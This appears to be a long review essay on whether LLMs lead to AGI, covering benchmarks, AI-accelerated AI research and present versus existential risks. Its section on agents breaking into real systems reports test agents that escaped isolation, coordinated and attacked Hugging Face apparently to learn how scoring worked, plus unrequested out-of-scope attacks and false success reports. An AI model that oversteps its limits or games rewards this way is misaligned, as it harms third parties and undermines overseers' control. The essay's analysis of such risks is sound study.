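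Models also do worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed at well over half of both. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied.

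Naam is right about the gap, but OpenAI's figures had improved a lot since March, when its agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones. Staff may have changed what they asked the agents to do as the models got better, so the trend is hard to interpret in either direction. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

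### Where models still fall short

*Learning from experience.* A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn the rules of a game while playing it, but not that it will remember anything a week later. Sutton objected that LLMs do not keep learning while in use. Keeping their reasoning between moves, as OpenAI did, addresses this only within one game. A proper test would have a model play a hundred games in turn, then check whether playing the earlier games reduced the number of moves it needed in the hundredth and whether it could still play the first. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor METR's time horizons measure this.

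*Physical skill.* If text and pictures teach a model little about the physical world, as LeCun argues, models trained mainly on them should be bad at controlling robots. Astra's results on the household tasks in Larchenko's study already counted against this. In November, Anthropic made a stronger claim, quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Fable 5.2 beat other leading models, and most systems built specifically for robots, at controlling a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Its demonstration video showed Fable controlling robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. This is the developer's own account, and a model can beat other systems and still fail often. Videos of chosen tasks also don't show how many attempts failed. Still, if LeCun is right, one would not expect a general model to outperform specialised robot controllers.

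*Long computer tasks.* Models can finish some very large jobs. Genewein and colleagues mention one in which AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This kind of coding is unusually easy to check along the way because the old program shows what the new one should do. Ordinary office work has no such reference. When OpenAI launched Astra, it called the model the world's best at using a computer. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

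*Research judgement.* In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would need much more work. Research judgement lacks the quick, reliable feedback that reinforcement learning needs.

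Mathematics does provide that feedback. thezvi's *AI #196* reported on 26 November that Claude and a mathematician, Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is a commentator's brief report, and a checked proof settles the question only if the formal statement matches the hypothesis. If the proof holds up, the claim that LLMs merely recombine what they have read would be very hard to defend in mathematics. It would also be remarkable that models can help prove the Riemann Hypothesis when, in METR's results, they could not design one useful test.

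### Which arguments have lost ground

The critics' case has weakened most on whether LLMs can adapt to unfamiliar problems. An LLM given an ordinary memory can now work out the rules of a strange game and win it in fewer moves than most people who finish it. It is no longer reasonable to say that LLMs can only retrieve stored patterns or can't build any kind of world model. The claim that accumulating errors confine them to short tasks is also weaker now, especially for tasks where software can check the work.

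On the other hand, the results count against the idea that more text and larger models would be enough by themselves, since models without reasoning still fail the 2019 puzzles. They also weaken the case for inferring job performance from benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR made the same point about Anthropic, warning that gains on easily checked tasks might overstate real improvement.

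Sutton's point about lasting learning still stands, as does LeCun's about messy physical environments, where there is still little evidence against him. Believers can still argue that developers will fix these weaknesses as they fixed earlier ones, and scores on finished benchmarks cannot settle whether they will.

A high score can refute the claim that LLMs will never do a particular thing, but it can't establish general intelligence, because a model might pass every existing test and still fail a future one. ARC Prize likewise called Astra's result meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games in its test have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

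Benchmark scores don't show how far models still are from AGI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, where every step is the same size. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, an AI that finishes every level in twice as many moves as a person scores 25%, and halving its moves would quadruple its score. The jump from 0.5% to 99.9% in five months therefore shows that models improved quickly at these games, but not that they covered nearly all of the distance to AGI.

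## How much current models speed up AI research

People could use generative models as research tools to help build an AGI quite unlike the models themselves, much as engineers used slide rules to design early computers.

The strongest version of this idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same job even better. In a METR note (2026), economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found that some writers apply the term to any help that AI gives to AI development, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential progress or for development that needs no people. Only the first has clearly happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a growing AI share of research work does not by itself show a continuing process of improvement.

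### Why writing most of the code is not enough

Research has many steps, and speeding up some of them leaves the rest as slow as before. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI accelerates, and s is how many times as fast AI makes that work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of which are spent on programming. If AI makes the programming five times as fast, those 30 days shrink to 6. The project then takes 76 days, so it goes about 1.3 times as fast.

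| Share of time accelerated (f) | Acceleration of that share (s) | Length of a 100-day project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 76 days | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | unlimited | 70 days | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 28 days | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | unlimited | 20 days | 5 |

Because f is a share of time, not lines of code, a company whose AI writes 80% of its code doesn't necessarily belong in the lower half of the table. If programming used to take 30% of the project's time and AI now writes 80% of the code instantly, f is 0.24, and the project goes only about 1.3 times as fast.

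Researchers spend the rest of their time choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. An agent that writes a training script in a minute still has to wait for the training to finish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while final training runs used 10%.

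The formula can mislead because it assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less work to produce, people also take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But if nobody would have spent four years on those errors, the fixes didn't save Anthropic four years. AI can also create new delays. Claude now produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become a bottleneck.

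### When the loop would sustain itself

For AI progress to accelerate without outside help, each improvement in AI has to generate more than enough extra research to produce another of the same size. That gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run. If one improvement generates enough research for 60% of another, that 60% leads to 36%, and so on. The gains shrink each round, and their total approaches 2.5 times the original improvement. If the figure were 110% instead, each round would be bigger than the last.

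I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, because even fully automated research can slow down if ideas become harder to find quickly enough. They write the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three quantities, which can be simplified to:

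$$r \times u \times k > 1$$

- r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithms' efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines human staff, AI researchers and computing for experiments.
- u is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point of AI capability.
- k is the number of points of capability that come from a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

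They take r to be about 1, because algorithms, research staff and experimental computing have each been improving or growing about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On that scale k is about 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if u is more than 1/6.5, which means each extra point has to make research at least 15% or so more productive.

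To see how close the loop is to sustaining itself, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which on this calculation is less than the 15% needed for the loop to sustain itself. To reach 15%, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

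Even 9% a point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to human labour. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total research output by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% a point.

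But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If staff productivity had risen from two to four times its original level over just the last four points, the recent rate would be 19%, above the threshold. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose".

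A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a good deal. In the same model, if staff and computing keep growing at a steady rate, a loop at 9% a point would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it. A loop at 3% a point would make them improve about 1.2 times as fast. So a doubling in a company's pace of progress doesn't prove that it has a self-sustaining loop.

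Limited computing power is probably the most important of several things that could weaken the loop as it speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case they describe, capability equals the amount of training computing multiplied by the smaller of that amount and the quality of the algorithms. If both are 10, capability is 100, and it stays at 100 even if the quality of the algorithms rises to 1,000. AI researchers can't build chip factories or data centres as fast as they write code, and local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

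AI may also improve only some parts of training. If two processes each use half the computing and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total computing needed falls by just under half. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall until AI could help with the other process.

How fast AI improves also depends on how long each generation takes to build, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If each generation is 1.5 times as good as the last and takes six months to build, AI becomes 2.25 times as good in a year. If each takes one month, AI becomes about 130 times as good. The paper also finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, although growth can still be faster than exponential.

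### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic has published much of the available evidence. All the results in this table are self-reported.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, not time saved |
| Code merged per engineer per day | In the second quarter of 2026, 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
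| Staff estimates of their own output with AI | Median of about 4 times, from 130 research staff in March 2026 | No comparison with people working without AI |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times | Depends on how inefficient the starting code is |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic used its own models to do the rating |

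The first and last rows show that writing code and directing research are still far apart. By Amdahl's law, the staff estimate of a fourfold gain would require AI to have taken over work that used to fill at least three quarters of their time, even if it did that work instantly. This is possible for some people, but hard to believe of the typical researcher in a company where people still chose most of the research directions.

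Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's choice or the researcher's was better. It favoured Claude Mythos Preview's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of five months earlier. But the researcher was already known to have chosen badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it favoured the models' choices only about 20% of the time. The test is good evidence that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

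OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI reported low success rates on longer research tasks, which suggests that this intern is unreliable.

OpenAI's researchers are using coding agents more. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At $600 a day, a researcher would use about $150,000 worth of computing in a working year. Cunningham and colleagues add that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research computing used by coding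 agents grew 100-fold in six months. Both figures suggest that researchers find the agents useful, but they measure what goes into research, not how much more research gets done.

*2027*, a personal blog by The Random Archivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". The blog also reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement.

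### What happens when outsiders check

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 programmers working on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models of early 2025 are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the present, but the error in people's estimates is more likely to persist. In a METR survey from May 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure.

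*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents can do AI research themselves. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from the data that a model for tables was trained on. The answers weren't online, so an agent could not look them up.

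For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference. They gave one of Claude's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug, which the organisers had to fix. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the project's 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

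The agents' research judgement was much worse. They began with sensible ideas, many close to the original researchers' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on the persona question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half its budget for model use. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing direction.

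Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the faults were basic: one paper concluded that no useful signal existed after testing only a handful of candidates, and both ran over the page limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested Claude Opus 5, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. In November, METR found that newer models failed to design a single useful test of AI, which suggests that the weakness in judgement has lasted.

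The AI reviewers' comments suggest a possible remedy. If AI can recognise poor research, developers could reward agents for work that passes its review. But both papers were bad, so this experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers would also have rejected good ones.

### The dispute about an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the work that led to modern AI. According to the Israeli news site Srugim, they argued that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, a single organisation might command the equivalent of millions of first-rate researchers. They expected that within the next few years AI would be able to automate research projects that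 now take people months.

Their three main concerns were that new means of attack might appear faster than countries could build defences, that people might no longer understand how research decisions were made, and that whoever was ahead might gain exceptional economic and military power. They wanted governments to require regular reports on automated research, place independent inspectors inside companies, limit how much AI systems may improve in a set period, and prepare emergency plans.

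The comparison with millions of researchers is more useful for understanding the supply of labour than the speed of research, because those researchers would have to share the same chips. But the paper makes a good argument for preparing early, since governments would have little time to act if an intelligence explosion did begin.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Ramez Naam, a technology writer, agrees that AI is helping to improve AI, but estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That gap is much bigger than the one between 9% and 15% in Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation. However, if labour is only a third of research effort, the gain of 3%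 a point leaves the loop about five times too weak, at the bottom of Naam's range. Amodei and Naam can both be right if Amodei means only that the feedback has begun.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sums up Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress will need exponentially more computing and money. Finally, Naam saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that each unit of progress has been costing more and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

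*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the amount of work people can do grows faster than the difficulty. If the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last one, but AI lets a company do three times as much work a month, the improvement arrives in two thirds of the time. The shortage of chips is a stronger reason than rising difficulty to doubt that progress will speed up, because it limits how much of that work the company can do.

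Newer evidence has weakened Naam's last reason. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to Noahpinion, METR later examined the company's internal data and concluded that progress had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

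These findings cover only one company. They rely on Anthropic's own capability index and on data that outsiders can't check, and the 80% figure is openly a guess. Woodhouse thinks a doubled pace would largely meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement. It would not meet the definition the company published in June, which requires an AI system to design and develop its successor without people. Under the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a doubling could also come from a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself.

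AI's help can't explain all of the field's recent acceleration. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dated the faster trend in its index to early 2024, a year before Claude Code existed. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

### New methods or known ones

Whether AI-assisted research leads beyond LLMs depends on what kind of research AI can do. If agents only apply known methods faster, they will mostly help improve LLMs. An AGI with a quite different design might need ideas nobody has had yet.

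So far, agents have been best at improving things when they have a clear score. In a project that Anthropic published in April, agents looked for ways in which a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. This was real invention, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

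Agents have more trouble when people have already found the easy improvements. The Decoder describes a METR test that used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, averaging about 4% each. METR very roughly estimates that each further 1% had taken a person about 16 hours, spent mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

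*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The comparison helps explain how Claude could speed up Anthropic's training code 52 times when other agents gained so little on NanoGPT, where contestants had already found most of the easy improvements. The limit on what agents can improve isn't fixed, though. Kirgis and colleagues mention that another company, Prime Intellect, reports that its agents beat a human baseline in the same contest by searching many training configurations.

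A few AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three that the system AI Scientist-v2 submitted to a conference workshop in 2025 scored above the acceptance threshold. A paper by another system, Zochi, got into a leading language-research conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript. But acceptance is weak evidence that a paper contains an important new method. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that a second round of review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Companies also don't have to say how many AI-written papers failed. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality. They made new datasets and some new methods, but mostly built on earlier work.

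Anthropic replies that AI progress rarely depends on great discoveries. It says ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. This is a good reason to expect agents to speed up work on LLMs. It is a weaker reason to expect them to speed up progress towards AGI if LeCun is right that AGI needs a new design, because rare discoveries would then matter most.

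Patel is more hopeful. According to Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models have suddenly become very good, where they reach many easy results by combining persistence with wide knowledge. But proofs take little time or computing power to check, whereas a new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks on thousands of chips.

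New designs are also at a disadvantage because early versions usually perform worse than mature rivals, so an agent that keeps only changes that raise the score will tend to discard them. The first jet engines, for example, were less fuel-efficient than the best piston engines. Somebody has to decide that a poor early result is worth pursuing, and the agents in the Kirgis study were especially bad at this.

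Improving known methods could still lead to a new kind of AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents trying only to raise benchmark scores might come across an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps updating itself while in use. That would address Sutton's main objection to LLMs. No such discovery is known, and until agents make one, they contribute to other designs mainly through engineering.

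## Harms from today's systems and risks from a later general system

Today's generative AI can cause direct harm, meaning damage from existing systems through misuse, error or the system's own unauthorized actions. The agents that help with AI research can also break into computers, and the models behind them can write fraudulent emails as easily as code. These harms do not depend on whether generative models ever lead to AGI. Fears about AGI mostly concern an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

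### How the risks differ

| | Direct harm from today's systems | Existential catastrophe from a later general system |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone misuses a model, a model makes a mistake, or an agent exceeds its instructions | A system pursues goals that conflict with people's interests, or a small group uses it to seize power |
| Abilities required | Those that models already have | Enough to control critical systems and prevent a shutdown |
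| Scale | From one person to a whole country | Everyone |
| Reversibility | Society recovers, though some victims do not | None, by definition |
| Evidence | Victims, police records, experiments and incident reports | Arguments, scenarios and the behaviour of weaker systems |
| Remedy | Can improve after each failure | Has to work the first time |

Reversibility matters most, because people can learn from a mistake only if they can recover from it. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the example of the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which did not involve generative AI and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The hospitals recovered and could strengthen their defences before the next attack, but nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe.

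Direct harm from today's systems is much easier to prove than the risk from a later general system, because police can count the victims of a fraud but nobody can measure the probability of a future catastrophe. Direct harm is not necessarily the bigger problem, though. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people would have an expected toll of eight million.

### What the UK government expected, and what happened

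In October 2023 the UK government covered the two subjects in separate papers. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* looks about 18 months ahead and leaves out military uses. It predicts that generative AI will mostly amplify existing risks, and mentions only in passing that experts disagree on whether the technology is a step towards AGI. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* looks ahead to 2030 and discusses existential risk. It says the evidence could not rule this risk out, although many experts thought it very unlikely.

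Today's harms and the risks from a later general system are less separate than the titles suggest. Annex A argues that a model's risks come from its abilities and how people use it, not from how many tasks it can do as well as a human, so a system could be very dangerous without being AGI. It also predicts that future risks will include more acute versions of today's.

The forecasts in Annex B use a fixed scale of probabilities, so readers can check them.

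| Forecast for the period to 2025 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI development slows down | Unlikely (25–35%) | It did not |
| Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | They did not, though DeepSeek came close in January 2025 |
| Criminals' use of AI makes scams, impersonation and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely (80–90%) | Many cases, but no reliable measure of AI's share |
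| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks that used to be beyond them | Almost certain (95–100%) | Anthropic reported such cases in August 2025 |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | Not fully, but a spying campaign in September 2025 came close |
| Physical supply chains still hinder sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | No known counterexample |

This is a good record, though several of the forecasts were safe and others can't be wrong. For example, the paper says that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, but "could" isn't one of the terms on the scale.

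The paper's forecast for politics was less accurate. It said the risks to political systems would become as significant as those from hacking and fraud by 2025, but Bales, writing in February 2025, thought disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results so far. The paper also said that threats nobody had anticipated were almost certain to emerge. One that is missing from its list of main risks is damage to users' relationships and mental health, which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) count among the harms that now worry the public.

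The evidence of harm from today's systems is most concrete for fraud. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the company's finance chief and several colleagues were all fakes. Heiding and colleagues tested a cheaper method, phishing emails, in a 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers. About 54% of those sent emails that an AI system had researched and written for them personally clicked a link, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate for generic spam was 12%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the rates are uncertain, but the difference from spam is too big to be chance.

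Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, explain why criminals could benefit from models that were still too unreliable for serious work. A fraudster loses almost nothing when an email fails, so a model that succeeds half the time is already useful, whereas a security service that relies on a wrong answer may miss an attack. They also warn that police may spend time looking for the child in a computer-generated abuse image when no such child exists, leaving less time for real victims.

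The best-documented case of hacking comes from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also produced false reports of success, which slowed the attackers. All of this is Anthropic's own account, though it is unflattering to the company.

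Help with biological weapons would be far more serious. The best evidence on this risk is reassuring but weak. Janjeva and colleagues thought there was a big gap between questioning a chatbot and making a lethal material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested that gap with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Researchers randomly gave some access to LLMs, while the rest had only the internet. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

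Those percentages are about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the true completion rate with LLMs could be anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without them to nearly three times that rate. In this trial, the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. The trial can't tell us what trained biologists could do with them, and no similar trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

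### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

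These incidents only partly fit either column of the comparison. The damage was limited and people could stop it, as with other direct harms, but no criminal chose the targets. The developers had asked the agents to hack within a test, and the agents went outside it. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. That resembles a familiar fault of reinforcement learning, in which a model finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task, though here the shortcut involved attacking another company's computers.

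So developers can lose control of systems that fall well short of AGI on most definitions. The loss was temporary, and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to gain lasting power or could have prevented a shutdown, which a takeover would require. Still, OpenAI traced the attack only after the victim had announced it, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents more than three months after the first one. A system that worked faster or concealed its activity could have done more damage before it was caught.

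Human error partly caused Anthropic's cases, and more careful testing should prevent some repeats. It is less clear that better models will solve the problem. According to TNW, the UK AI Security Institute reported in September on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra with its hacking safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison covers only two models, but it does not support the hope that more capable models will stay within their limits on their own.

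One of the UK government's five scenarios for 2030 came fairly close to these events. In it, highly autonomous agents pursue their goals at the expense of everything else and hijack other people's data and computing power. The officials imagined this happening in the late 2020s with open-source agents released without much safety work, but the actual events happened in 2026 inside two of the leading laboratories.

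### Catastrophe without AGI

Some philosophers think that lesser harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many AI systems cause smaller disruptions. These disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission does noticeable harm.

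Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into wars.

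Bales divides a similar argument into three claims, which makes it easier to see where it could fail:

- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
- Together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would have done separately.
- The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

There is already good evidence for the first claim. The second is plausible for some combinations of harms: a blackout, for example, would last longer if false messages sent repair crews to the wrong places. But harms can also weaken each other. People who have learned to distrust what they see online are harder to reach with true information, but they are also harder to defraud. Bales leaves out benefits such as better cyberdefence because he is asking how things could go badly wrong and whether that possibility deserves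 study. His argument therefore doesn't show how likely such an outcome is.

The third claim is the hardest to defend. Civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now so interconnected that a local failure can become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a crisis could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from the worst of the pandemic. Permanent damage would probably need something more, such as a nuclear war, an engineered disease or a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow.

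*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that harms from existing AI systems could make other existential risks more likely or harder to manage. For example, a convincing fake video during a nuclear standoff could raise the chance of war even if AI had no other part in it.

The description "without AGI" also needs some qualification. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, AI systems maintain and improve themselves and have taken over a large share of all jobs, which would meet the loosest definitions of AGI. Bales assumes that AI will equal or exceed people at a growing range of tasks. Both scenarios therefore require considerable progress beyond the models available when they were written, but they don't require a single system that outwits everyone.

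Bales also assumes that agents will not pursue harmless-looking goals with radically unexpected strategies. That was reasonable in early 2025, but it looks doubtful now that hundreds of agents have attacked a company, apparently to find out how a test was scored. If the assumption is wrong, the danger is greater than in his model, and accumulating harms become harder to distinguish from a takeover.

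### Whether talk of AGI distracts from present harm

The open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI training annoyed some researchers. Three days later, the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published a reply by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They wrote that the letter ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and large-scale theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They warned that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves" with imaginary utopias or apocalypses.

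Others soon joined in. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's "AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned against letting such fears distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The other side could be dismissive too. Kasirzadeh recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, asked in 2023 about Gebru's concerns, said they were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

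*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether concern about AI's existential risk reduces public concern about its present harms. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated various risks. If existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms, those who read them should have rated bias, misinformation and job losses as less serious than the control group did.

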